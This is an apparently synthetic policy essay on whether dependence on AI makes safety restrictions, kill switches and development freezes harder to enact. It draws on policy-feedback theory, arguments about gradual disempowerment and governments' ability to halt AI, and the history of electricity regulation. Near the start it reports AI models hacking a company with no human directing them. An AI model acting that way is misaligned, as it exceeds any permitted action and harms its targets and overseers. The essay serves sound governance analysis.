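# Perceived indispensability of AI and the political feasibility of safety rules

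## What it means to call AI indispensable, and which rules are at stake

Perceived indispensability is the belief, true or not, that people or institutions could not manage without a technology. As more people, firms and governments come to believe this about artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether that belief reduces what governments can do to make AI safe. Legislators who think that hospitals, banks and power companies cannot run without AI may hesitate to restrict it. They may also conclude that a technology so much depends on needs stricter rules than an ordinary product.

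Most of the debate concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text and computer code on request and increasingly carry out whole tasks alone. Safety rules for them aim to prevent serious harm, whether from people misusing a model or from a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. In 2026 models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hacked the AI startup Hugging Face with no person directing the attack. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that members of both parties in Congress cited the incident when they introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". It is unclear whether officials would use such a power against a system that millions of people work with every day.

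### Belief and dependence

Dependence is the actual loss people or institutions would suffer if access ended, given the substitutes they have. It can differ greatly from the loss they expect. Suppose a shop owner writes all her business letters with one chatbot and is sure that no other would do. The company shuts it down, she switches to a rival's chatbot, and after an afternoon of getting used to it, her letters are as good as before.

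People can also depend on AI without knowing it. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, according to a US Treasury report cited in *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Most bank customers have probably given this little thought, but they would notice if the banks stopped using it.

Before a government acts, voters, lobbyists and legislators must rely on their beliefs about how much harm a restriction would do. The actual harm appears only afterwards and may be smaller or larger than expected. A mistaken belief can block a rule that would have done little harm, and a rule can pass easily but then collapse because its drafters overlooked a real dependence on AI.

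It matters, too, what exactly people depend on: one product, AI services in general, or continued progress in AI.

A rival product can substitute for a single AI product, but switching takes work. A firm may have to move its stored data, rewrite its instructions and retest any software that uses the model. Two rival products can also run on the same foundation model and fail together. As ARI points out, only a handful of companies build these large general-purpose models, on which other firms build their own products.

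For AI services in general, the substitutes are human workers, older software or doing without. These tend to get worse as firms cut staff and people lose practice. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, expect AI to displace human labor gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. The harm from a failure also depends on where the AI is used. If a model fails at a bank, they write, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but if an AI-enabled control system fails at a water utility, the pipes may run dry.

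Dependence on continued progress is different, because people would lose nothing they have today if progress slowed or stopped. An office worker who could not do without today's chatbot may not care whether a better one arrives next year. But developers and their investors count on selling better models, and military planners fear that an adversary will get them first. In a January 2026 memorandum that ARI quotes, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend.)

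### Essential service, critical infrastructure and public utility

In general use, an essential service is one whose interruption would endanger life, safety, health or basic participation in society. The law has several narrower or wider definitions, with quite different consequences.

The strictest standard comes from labor law. A committee of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, hears complaints about limits on trade union rights. *Freedom of Association*, a digest of the committee's decisions, counts a service as essential if interrupting it "would endanger the life, personal safety or health" of all or part of the population. Hospitals, electricity, water, the telephone and air traffic control meet the test. Banking, ports, postal services, schools and computer services for collecting excise duties and taxes do not. Economic damage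 by itself is never enough. The list can change with circumstances. Garbage collection, for example, may become essential once a strike has lasted long enough to threaten public health. By this standard, a general-purpose chatbot would probably fail today, while an AI system that keeps a power grid stable might qualify as part of the electricity service.

Once a service counts as essential in this sense, a government may restrict or ban strikes by the people who provide it, but must offer them impartial conciliation and arbitration in return. The label puts no safety duty on the employer. Its legal force is also open to dispute. The International Court of Justice found in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) that the convention protects the right to strike, but it did not decide the scope of that right or the conditions for using it. The International Organisation of Employers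 (IOE) regards the committee's conclusions as non-binding guidance and maintains that there is no internationally recognized definition of essential services.

European legislators chose a wider definition. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) covers services crucial for economic activities or the environment as well as for public health, safety and vital social functions, so it includes banking. It defines critical infrastructure as any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service. National authorities must identify the organizations whose failure would cause significant disruption. Their criteria include how many users rely on the organization, how far other sectors depend on it, its market share and the available alternatives. These criteria come close to a legal measure of dependence. Under them, a chatbot with many devoted users but several equal rivals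 would look less critical than a little-known system with no replacement.

Organizations on the list must assess their risks, take measures to withstand disruption and report serious incidents. Banks and digital infrastructure providers are exempt from those duties because other EU laws already impose comparable ones.

In the United States, Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section applies the term to systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The federal government recognizes 16 such sectors, and in August 2026 AI was not among them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has proposed four tests for adding one, which ARI sets out:

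- The sector must be a coherent group of assets or systems with common functions.
- Disrupting it must do debilitating harm.
- Existing rules must leave its risks poorly managed.
- The sector must stand to gain from the coordination that designation brings.

A sector's importance is not enough to get it designated as critical infrastructure. In 2024 the White House declined to add space systems and the bioeconomy to its list of critical infrastructure sectors. Officials explained that space technology was already part of many other sectors, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough.

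ARI argues that AI passes all four tests. Designation would give the sector a lead federal agency, mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and a process for setting security standards. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar case for data centers and recommends a single federal framework, partly to reduce barriers to building more of them. Companies would have their own reasons to welcome designation. It brings threat intelligence, security software and help after attacks, often free of charge, according to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026).

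The American "critical infrastructure" label would give safety regulators grounds to demand more of AI companies, but it could also make AI systems harder to switch off. Under the U.S. Code, it is national policy that any disruption of critical infrastructure be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect". Congress was thinking of attacks and accidents, but an official who wanted to switch off a designated AI system would still have to explain why the government should cause the kind of disruption its own policy is meant to prevent.

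"Public utility" is a much older category, covering businesses that provide a basic service under special legal duties, such as serving everyone at fair prices. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, says American law identifies utilities by family resemblance. Over time the category has included railroads, electricity, the telephone, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses. Such businesses usually provide a service that many other activities need, and competition works badly, either because few firms can supply the service efficiently or because customers find it hard to switch. The law aims at reliable service, fair terms and wide access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he foresees intelligence becoming "a utility like electricity or water".

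Some writers go further and discuss access as a right. Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, describes how access to a technology can change from a privilege into a right once people need it to take a meaningful part in society. OpenAI's head of policy, Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, wants governments to treat access to AI as a right now. A chatbot could meet Chen's test long before it met the ILO committee's test of danger to life and health.

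### A ladder of restrictions

What a rule takes away depends on whether it restricts training or inference. In training, developers feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves, which can take months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A government can stop the training of new models without restricting inference on existing ones.

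The table orders restrictions from mild to severe, by how much they take from people who already use AI.

| Restriction | What the government does | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on supply | Leaves the service running but sets terms, such as safety testing or incident reporting | Developers spend time and money on compliance; users may pay more or wait longer for new versions |
| Limit on certain users or uses | Bars some people or some purposes, such as help with hacking | The people it excludes lose access; everyone else keeps it |
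| Freeze | Stops new or more capable models while existing ones stay available | Developers and investors lose future sales; users lose only the improvements they hoped for |
| Withdrawal of one model | Ends access to a model that people already use | Its users must switch and its developer loses income; rival developers may gain |
| Shutdown of a whole service | Ends access to every model behind a service, or to AI services generally | Users of one company's service must move to another; if all services close, they must go back to human labor or older software |

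The first two steps overlap. An age limit sets terms of supply for the company that has to check ages, but it also cuts off a 15-year-old's access completely.

Developers, however, can lose more from a freeze than from a withdrawal. A company that has already replaced a model may lose little if a government orders the old one withdrawn, while a freeze could wipe out the revenue it borrowed against. Users can lose more from a withdrawal, and their dependence on today's services gives them no direct reason to oppose a freeze. The idea of a freeze also has some public support: *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which half of US adults said that AI development should be paused. But a freeze could still harm users, depending on how it was drafted. If it also blocked repairs to existing models, users would be left with known flaws.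 If it bound only one country's developers, hospitals and utilities there might have to defend themselves with aging tools against attackers whose models kept improving.

Withdrawal works best when the developer runs the model in its own data centers and can stop serving it. Some developers instead publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An order can stop them from distributing more copies, but people who already have the weights can keep running the model on their own machines.

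A shutdown would have the widest effects. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that one could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for it. Frazier finds that current proposals leave unclear who would order a shutdown, exactly what would be shut down and what would justify it. The practical effect would depend heavily on how many models were covered. If only one model had a dangerous ability, a power to stop systems capable of catastrophic harm would amount to withdrawal of that model, and its users could switch to another. If all the leading models had the ability, the same power could close most of the market at once.

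### Two hypotheses

The main hypothesis is that AI is politically harder to restrict when people see it as indispensable. Users would resist rules that threaten something they feel they need, companies would remind legislators of what voters would lose, and officials would avoid orders they might soon have to reverse. The rival hypothesis is that essential services attract more regulation, because people demand more tests, inspections and backup plans when a failure would do more damage.

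Pendleton and colleagues offer some support for both hypotheses. They call for safeguards because power, transport and communications increasingly rely on AI, as the rival hypothesis predicts. They want those safeguards now because they expect reversing course later to become prohibitively difficult, which is close to the main hypothesis. Each hypothesis could be right about different rules, since growing reliance might make conditions on supply more likely and withdrawal less likely. A single count of "AI regulation" would then hide both effects.

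The main hypothesis would gain support if heavy users of AI opposed even mild conditions more than light users of the same age, income and politics, if legislators gave users' reliance as their reason for weakening a bill, or if governments backed down from withdrawals that affect many users but not from those that affect few. The rival hypothesis would gain support if legislators gave reliance as their reason for passing rules, if new duties followed outages, or if the strictest rules applied to the uses of AI whose failure would do the most harm.

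Trends alone cannot show whether dependence on AI makes safety rules harder to pass. AI has become more capable and more widely used at the same time, so a growing number of laws might reflect fear of what it can do and have little to do with how much people need it. A bill might fail more because of lobbying money or rivalry with China than because users depend on AI. Restrictions that nobody proposed are even harder to study. If legislators assume that voters would never accept losing a popular AI service, they will not write the bill, and there will be no recorded defeat to count as evidence for the main hypothesis.

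## Theory: how dependence could block restriction, and how it could invite it

Restricting a widely used technology causes losses that voters notice at once and brings benefits that they may never see. If a government suspends a chatbot, users know within the hour, but if the suspension prevents a disaster, nobody can prove that the disaster would have happened. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a similar imbalance in innovation, whose benefits tend to be expected, concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and collective.

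The more people depend on AI, the more they lose on the first day of a restriction, and the stronger the evidence of future harm a legislator needs to justify it. Such evidence is scarce for the gravest harms that people fear from AI, because those harms have no precedent. This argument holds only if the restriction interrupts the service. A rule that makes developers report incidents takes nothing away from users on the first day, however much they depend on AI.

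### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, governments can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge's summary of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution.

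An AI system becomes harder to restrict once it turns into infrastructure. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, gives three signs of this: other organizations arrange their work around the system, people need access to it to take part in something, and replacing it causes serious disruption. A foundation model inside the software of thousands of firms could show all three, while a chatbot that answers questions on a shop's website probably shows none.

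The dilemma applies to conditions on supply, such as safety tests, as well as to withdrawals. A test causes little disruption before a model's release, but once other firms have built products on the model, the test may reveal a flaw that the developer cannot fix without breaking those products.

### Groups that defend what they have

Dependence can also create organized defenders. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed research on policy feedback, the process by which a policy or service creates groups that later defend it. For example, after Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organized to demand still better ones.

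People also make commitments that are hard to undo. Since 1939 the US Social Security system has paid pensions out of current workers' contributions. Under a private system, workers would save for their own retirement, so any generation that made the switch would have to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. Pierson thinks this partly explains why President Reagan could not restructure public pensions. In Britain, where no comparable scheme had matured, Margaret Thatcher's government shifted much more of the provision to private pensions.

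Pierson uses the economist Brian Arthur's list of conditions that favor this kind of lock-in: high starting costs, skills that improve with practice, gains from using what others use, and a wish to back the option everyone expects to win. AI meets several of them, since data centers are expensive and staff learn how a particular model behaves. A firm that has fitted its software to one model has a reason to oppose that model's withdrawal, but much less reason to oppose a freeze.

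The theory comes from the study of government programs, so it applies to a private service only by analogy. It also allows for programs that provoke opposition. Middle-class reformers came to regard the Civil War pensions as a patronage scandal, and their distaste held back federal social spending until the New Deal. Regulation can also create opponents. In the early 1970s Congress passed laws that applied to many industries at once, and companies that had little else in common formed or revived joint lobbies against them. A broad AI law could have a similar effect, because so many industries use AI. Pierson admits that it is unknown how often these reactions occur.

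### Users as political allies

Veterans had to organize before politicians feared them, but Culpepper and Thelen argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2019) that users of a large online platform can protect it without organizing. People use Amazon or Google every day and come to rely on them. Politicians expect anger if they interfere, so they avoid the subject or propose something weaker. This "platform power" comes from a company's direct connection with its users, unlike the power it gets from lobbying or threatening to invest elsewhere.

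Companies can also call on their users openly. When American cities proposed rules that Uber opposed, it often added a tab to its app that let riders send their objections to the city government. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* reports that Google used its services to lobby Australians against laws that would make it pay for news.

Dependence alone does not produce this loyalty, so Culpepper and Thelen's argument supports both rival hypotheses. People depend on the electricity grid at least as much as on Amazon, but Culpepper and Thelen point out that no one loves their electricity company. Customers have no other supplier and fear high prices, so they want the state to keep the company in check. A platform has political protection when its users both need it and like it. An AI company that offers a good free chatbot might have that protection today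 but lose it after driving out its rivals and raising its prices, even though its users would then depend on it more.

The users must also be able to vote where the decision is made. Airbnb's guests mostly live outside the cities they visit, which helps explain why many mayors have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber. By the same reasoning, a government could withdraw an AI model with mostly foreign users with little political backlash at home.

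Culpepper and Thelen present their work as mainly conceptual, and the cases they use as illustrations predate today's chatbots. They cite a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information, while only 39% wanted the government to do it. This is consistent with the public trusting platforms more than regulators, but it does not show whether the people who relied on platforms most also trusted them most.

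### Lost skills and fallbacks

So far, people have defended AI because they would rather keep it, but they may also reach a point where they cannot manage without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps. Firms hand work to AI because those that insist on close human oversight become slower than their rivals. Firms and workers then stop investing in skills for tasks they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". As fewer people can do the work, AI becomes necessary, possibly before it can do the whole job well.

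Individuals face a similar pressure: when much of social and cultural life passes through AI systems, anyone who refuses to use them misses out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some activities may eventually require AI, much as dealing with a court often requires a lawyer.

They add that states have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less. Restricting AI would then become harder, because withdrawing AI would do more damage and the citizens who wanted restrictions would have less influence.

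The paper's final stage is a permanent loss of human control over society. The blocking hypothesis requires much less, since a legislature could, long before that stage, decide that withdrawing AI would do too much harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing tasks to AI does not by itself lead to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the power to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Whether they do depends partly on policy. For example, a hospital can keep training staff to work without AI, though this costs money.

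Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that speed the process but leave out those that would slow it. Jedlička expects an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI, much as policy feedback theory would suggest. But people who lose their jobs or their independence could form an opposing bloc. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Such movements do not always succeed, and the machine-breakers' direct impact was short-lived, but their existence counts against any theory in which growing dependence meets no resistance.

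### Why reliance could bring more rules

People who rely on a service have more to lose when it fails, so they may accept higher prices or slower updates in exchange for reliability. That willingness would give politicians a reason to require safety tests. Electricity customers, for example, may want the state to monitor the power company because they depend on it.

Reliance also gives the state its own reason to step in. The government can leave one business to deal with losing its chatbot, but it has to respond when thousands of businesses and public offices lose the same model on the same day. Herrera argues that regulators should judge AI infrastructure by how dependent people are on it, how few companies control it and how easily users could replace it, as well as by its accuracy and safety. On this view, dependence is a reason to regulate a system even if it works perfectly.

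Finally, a failure that affects millions of people attracts attention. The European Union was already drafting its data protection law when Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American and British intelligence agencies had collected data through the large platforms. Until then, companies had lobbied hard on the draft while the public largely ignored it. Culpepper and Thelen report that public outrage helped strengthen the law considerably, though they warn that angry consumers forget quickly.

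Growth can help regulators in another way. *The Social Control of Technology* suggests that rules become harder to impose as a technology spreads, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulation of pollution has usually caught up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up. As the number of cars grew, it became easier to argue that their exhaust mattered, and better engineering made it easier to argue that the remedy was affordable. Civil aviation and nuclear power became safe, despite their complexity, partly because a fairly small number of competent organizations ran them and almost everyone agreed that they needed strict control.

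Few organizations can train frontier models, just as few can produce nuclear power. But the use of AI is much more scattered, and the article counts diffuse, loosely defined technologies among the hardest to control. Regulating late also works only if the harm can be reversed, as when cleaner engines improve a city's air.

All these pressures favor conditions on supply, but they support a freeze much less and may work against a withdrawal. A hospital that relies on an AI system wants it tested but doesn't want it switched off. Regulators could ease that conflict by requiring hospitals to keep a second supplier or a manual procedure. Patients would then be safer during an outage, and officials could later withdraw a dangerous model with less disruption.

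### Barnett's closing window

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still halt the development of more capable AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors restraint, and the paper offers arguments but no measurements of its own. It assumes an international freeze in which countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Each country would check that the others complied.

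Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a freeze far more difficult, or impossible, and sorts them into four groups:

- **Hardware:** governments lose track of AI chips, or developers find ways to deceive the monitoring.
- **Training limits:** developers learn to build dangerous models below the limit, or to spread training across many small sites. Published estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.
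- **Dangerous models:** somebody trains or releases a model capable of catastrophe. Copying a model is so easy that no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.
- **Political feasibility:** society comes to depend on AI, AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections or fail to enforce the rules, or relations between the great powers change.

Barnett then rates how easily governments could reverse each development. Societal dependence is rated difficult to reverse, and company influence reversible. Five technical developments, including better training methods and the release of dangerous models, get the worst rating, "almost impossible". So although Barnett warns of a closing window, dependence is not the most lasting obstacle by these ratings.

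The gap between the two political ratings is plausible, because a legislature can limit corporate lobbying with one law but would need years to rebuild skills that a profession has lost. Yet Barnett also expects dependence and company influence to worsen each other's effects. If so, influence may be harder to reverse than its rating suggests, because companies could use their users' dependence to defend it.

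Barnett thinks a freeze should leave existing models available, partly because governments can police training much more easily than inference. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Keeping existing models available would also remove the most obvious objection to a freeze, that people would lose access to them. The remaining opposition would come mainly from developers and their investors, and from people hoping for future benefits such as medical breakthroughs.

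This arrangement has weak points. Inspectors must be able to tell training from inference, and if rival states did not trust the monitoring, they might insist on switching the chips off, which would also end the service. Existing models can also become more capable when they run for longer on a problem, so a limit on training may not fully stop progress. Leaving models available is safe only if none is already catastrophically dangerous. Otherwise governments would have to monitor or restrict inference too, and some users would experience the freeze as a withdrawal.

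Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance: "We may only know once we have passed a threshold". The paper therefore recommends early and relatively cheap steps, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report on their models' abilities. The same uncertainty makes the central claim hard to test, because nobody can show how close the window for restriction is to closing without knowing how much dependence is too much.

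### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple example can separate the effects of dependence on different rules. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million users in one country. Each of them pays $10 a month and would lose another $50 if the service stopped for a month, because there is no good rival. The government is considering three measures:

- a safety test that costs the developer $20 million a year
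- a one-year freeze on new models that costs the developer $300 million in expected sales
- a one-month withdrawal that costs users $500 million and the developer $100 million in refunds

Suppose also that the political cost of a measure equals the money people lose, and that dependence then doubles, so each user would lose $100 in a month without the chatbot. The table gives the costs before and after the doubling, in millions of dollars, for the basic case and then with one assumption changed at a time.

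| Assumption | Safety test | One-year freeze | One-month withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 20, then 20 | 300, then 300 | 600, then 1,100 |
| Expected sales of new models double along with dependence | 20, then 20 | 300, then 600 | 600, then 1,100 |
| The test takes the chatbot offline for three days, without refunds | 70, then 120 | 300, then 300 | 600, then 1,100 |
| Politicians give the developer's losses three times the weight | 60, then 60 | 900, then 900 | 800, then 1,300 |

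Withdrawal becomes more expensive in every row because it takes the service away. The other results depend on the assumptions. The cost of the freeze stays the same only if growing dependence does not lead investors to expect more from future models, and the cost of the test only if the service keeps running. In the last row, the freeze starts out more expensive than withdrawal and ends up cheaper.

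The table also leaves out the benefits of safety. Suppose the test removes a one-in-ten chance each year of a month-long breakdown. That protection is worth $50 million a year to users at first and $100 million after their dependence doubles, while the test still costs $20 million in the basic case. In this example, growing dependence strengthens the case for the rule.

### Where the blocking argument fails

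The example assumed that users had no alternative. If nine in ten could switch at once to an equally good rival, the withdrawal would cost $150 million at first and $200 million after the remaining users' dependence doubled. Politicians, however, respond to what users expect to lose, so a good rival does little to make the withdrawal politically easier if users do not believe it is good.

The argument is also weak when applied to narrow rules. Culpepper and Thelen accept that people have no reason to oppose a rule that protects them and leaves the service as convenient as before. But they mention research in which people say they value privacy and then give it up for a slightly lower price. A safety rule that raised prices might likewise be popular in surveys but unpopular once people had to pay them. Companies can also present a narrow rule as a threat to the whole service, and users may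 find it hard to tell whether that is true.

Users may turn against a service that harms them, even while they keep using it. Culpepper and Thelen expect a company that loses its users' confidence to lose political battles, whether or not it loses customers. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. In a poll soon afterwards, 56% of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, followed by Google at 5%. California then passed a broad privacy law, which went from draft to statute in a week.

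People can also object as citizens to a service that suits them as consumers. In Denmark, taxi companies and trade unions argued that Uber's fares might be low because its drivers evaded taxes, which would deprive the welfare state of money. The largest union paid for comic videos about a fictional Uber enthusiast that gained 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. The campaign succeeded even though Danish riders had the same reasons to like cheap fares as riders elsewhere.

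Harm to other people does not always have this effect. Culpepper and Thelen doubt that Amazon's customers will campaign against harsh conditions in its warehouses, because those conditions help make their deliveries fast and cheap. This suggests that leaked AI conversations or dangerous medical advice from AI would turn users into supporters of regulation more readily than warnings of a catastrophe none of them has experienced.

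## Historical evidence: electricity

Electricity went from a novelty to a necessity in about fifty years, and American governments restricted it at several points during that time. This makes it possible to compare how they treated the technology when people depended on it a little and when they depended on it heavily. Much else changed over those decades, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### New York cuts the wires

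In 1880 the Brush Electric Company lit part of Broadway with arc lamps, which produce a bright white light by passing current between carbon rods. One arc lamp could replace four or five gas lamps, according to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*, and business owners liked having their shop windows visible all night. Lighting companies supplied the lamps with high-voltage current through poorly maintained wires that hung from poles, tangled with telegraph and telephone lines. Wires regularly snapped under tension, wind or ice and sprayed sparks across the street, according to a local history by the City University of New York.

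In 1884 the state legislature ordered companies in large cities to bury their wires by November 1885, which proved impossible. It then created a board to plan underground conduits, and in 1887 it gave control of the city's wires to a new Board of Electrical Control. Progress was slow. Some companies still had no conduits to use, businesses repeatedly won court orders that blocked enforcement, and Brush threatened to leave the city if it had to bury its wires.

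In 1888, New Yorkers could still manage without electric light. When a blizzard brought down wires that March, the electric companies shut off most of their service, and people used gas and candles instead.

On October 8, 1889, a live wire killed a lineman in New York. The next day the board told electric-light companies to stop using their overhead wires until its expert had certified them safe, according to Justice Van Brunt's appeal ruling in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889). Mayor Hugh Grant had wanted the board to remove the bad wires at once. He said that rather than be responsible for a death, he "would not care if all the electric lights in the city stopped". On October 11 a second lineman died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd, and his burning body hung in full view. The next day the mayor ordered the removal of all badly insulated electric-light wires. By the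 evening of October 14, two companies had gone dark and more than 1,000 lights were out (Jonnes, *New York City's First Blackout*, 2004).

Three lighting companies sued and won an injunction. Where conduits were not ready, the city now had to give written notice of each defect and allow reasonable time for repairs before taking down a wire. The companies' investment seems to have weighed heavily in the judge's decision. In a note on the *Letter from Jacob Hobart Herrick to Thomas Alva Edison* from November 1889, Edison wrote that the judge's main point was the large sum one company had spent under the law, and asked whether a newspaper could rebut it. Edison was not neutral, since his company installed underground lines and he had publicly sided with the mayor, as the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported.

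The appeal court reversed the injunction. The companies had argued that the board refused them permits to make repairs. Judge Van Brunt answered that they could have asked a court to order the permits, and that they were responsible for inspecting the wires. "Human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure," he wrote. Another judge, Barrett, accepted that the companies had spent large sums in reliance on official permission and could not lose their property without compensation. He found that they had no right to keep dangerous wires, but could go on using safe overhead wires until the conduits were ready.

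The city then began cutting down overhead wires, and the December 28 issue of Harper's Weekly reported that the work had started, according to American Heritage's *1889 One Hundred Years Ago* (1989). *Electric Lighting*, a February 1890 article in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, describes miles of severed wire, dark nights and preparations to light the city with gas again. Brush had dismissed about 500 men. The article also claims that public electric lighting had "utterly collapsed" in New York, which was at most briefly true. CUNY reports that over the next few years all the poles came down and the wires went underground. The city was still removing overhead wires in November 1891, when it cut more than 20,000 feet belonging to one company, according to the court record in *Electric Power Co. v. Mayor*.

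New York thus withdrew a popular service for safety. This easily fits the main hypothesis, because many streets still had gas lamps and dependence on electric light was low. Investors objected most loudly in court, and they had more to lose than the pedestrians left without light.

The order of events matters more for AI policy. Five years of conditions on supply had achieved little, and the companies gave way only once the city was willing to turn off the lights. The threat of withdrawal made these milder conditions enforceable. If dependence on AI means that such a threat is not credible, conditions on its supply may be harder to enforce too.

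### Insull asks for regulation

In 1898, Samuel Insull called for public control of the electricity industry. He ran the Chicago Edison Company and was president of the National Electric Light Association (NELA), the main trade body. Reformers wanted cities to own the power plants. In a speech on June 7, which Bradley (2010) reprints in *The Insull Speech of 1898*, Insull proposed instead giving one company the exclusive right to serve each area and letting public bodies set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit.

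Insull based his argument on interest. Power companies borrow heavily to build plants and lines, and he called interest by far the largest part of their costs. Lenders charge more when a rival may take the customers. Suppose one plant costing $1 million can serve a whole town, and a company protected from competition can borrow the money at 5%. Its customers must cover $50,000 of interest a year. If two rivals each build such a plant and borrow at 8%, the same customers must cover $160,000. Insull added that competing companies always merged in the end, leaving customers to pay for the duplication.

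Events in New York confirmed his view of mergers. By 1899 the Consolidated Gas Company had absorbed its smaller competitors, and in 1900 it merged with the Edison company. The same owner now controlled the gas that the city had fallen back on in 1889 and much of the city's electricity.

According to *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (McDonald, 1958), Insull's proposal "shocked contemporaries" because he insisted that a natural monopoly required public control. Most other power company heads opposed him at first. His speech did not specify what kind of public body should set prices, but he went on to campaign for state commissions, which would take price-setting away from city politicians.

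By 1922 nearly every state had a regulatory law of this kind. Russell (1922), in *The Public Utilities*, a booklet by a director of a utility company, sets out the terms of the bargain. Companies gained:

- recognition as monopolies
- prices high enough to cover their costs and attract new capital
- some protection from special taxes

In return, they gave up:

- the freedom to set their own prices
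- profits above a reasonable level
- the choice to let service lapse, since they now had a duty to keep it continuous and satisfactory

Regulation grew with reliance on electricity, as the rival hypothesis predicts. But the companies had asked for it, partly to avoid public ownership, and it made their investments safer. Sitaraman notes that because utility law both restrains and benefits businesses, some scholars describe it as a check on monopoly and others as regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulators. A count of new laws would not show both effects. Russell's list of principles also deals almost entirely with money and service, and does not mention the danger of electricity.

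### The campaign against public ownership

Russell argued that utilities were indispensable, writing that without them "the Civilization of Cities Must Perish from the Earth". He asked readers to imagine a hospital without fans in the summer heat, or a city whose workers had to live within walking distance of their jobs. He observed that each new use made the public's dependence "more definite".

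He praised the state commissions and did not conclude that the state should leave utilities alone. He argued that the public should let companies earn an adequate return because nobody would otherwise lend them money to expand, and that customers would end up paying any special taxes through their bills. He used the appeal to dependence to influence the terms of regulation in the companies' favor.

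In the 1920s, NELA made its own case on a far larger scale, with a campaign to turn Americans against public ownership. It represented more than 500 of the largest private power companies, which produced over 90% of the country's electricity. DeSmog (2023) cites the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who rank the campaign among the largest propaganda efforts.

In 1928 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, began a long inquiry into the utility industry at the Senate's request. Its first phase examined the industry's propaganda in schools, colleges and the press, according to Time's *Power Probe*. The industry could not easily dismiss the evidence, because most of it came from utility associations and their state publicity committees, as the FTC explained in its 1934 annual report. Telephone companies in the Bell System had helped fund those committees,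 and nearly all of these companies stopped paying in 1928 and 1929.

It is hard to tell how much the campaign changed people's minds. Private companies dominated the industry throughout the 1920s, but they already had the plants, the exclusive territories and the support of state law. Exposing the campaign may have had more effect than the campaign itself. By the time investigators moved on to the companies' finances, legislators had seen that the industry was willing to manipulate schoolbooks and newspapers, so they had reason to doubt its other claims.

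Time expected the second phase to be the more explosive, since it would touch people's wallets.

### Congress breaks up the owners

By then a few holding companies controlled much of the industry by owning shares in the operating companies that generated power and billed customers. State commissions regulated the operating companies but usually had no authority over the holding companies.

This gap undermined the bargain that Insull had proposed. A holding company could sell management or engineering services to the power companies it controlled, at prices it effectively chose. The Federal Trade Commission found that profits on these services ranged from 50% to more than 300% of their cost. At 300%, work that cost the holding company $100,000 would cost the power company $400,000. Because the rules based electricity prices on costs, the power company could count the whole $400,000 as an expense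 and recover it from customers unless the state commission objected. This gave the owners a reason to inflate costs.

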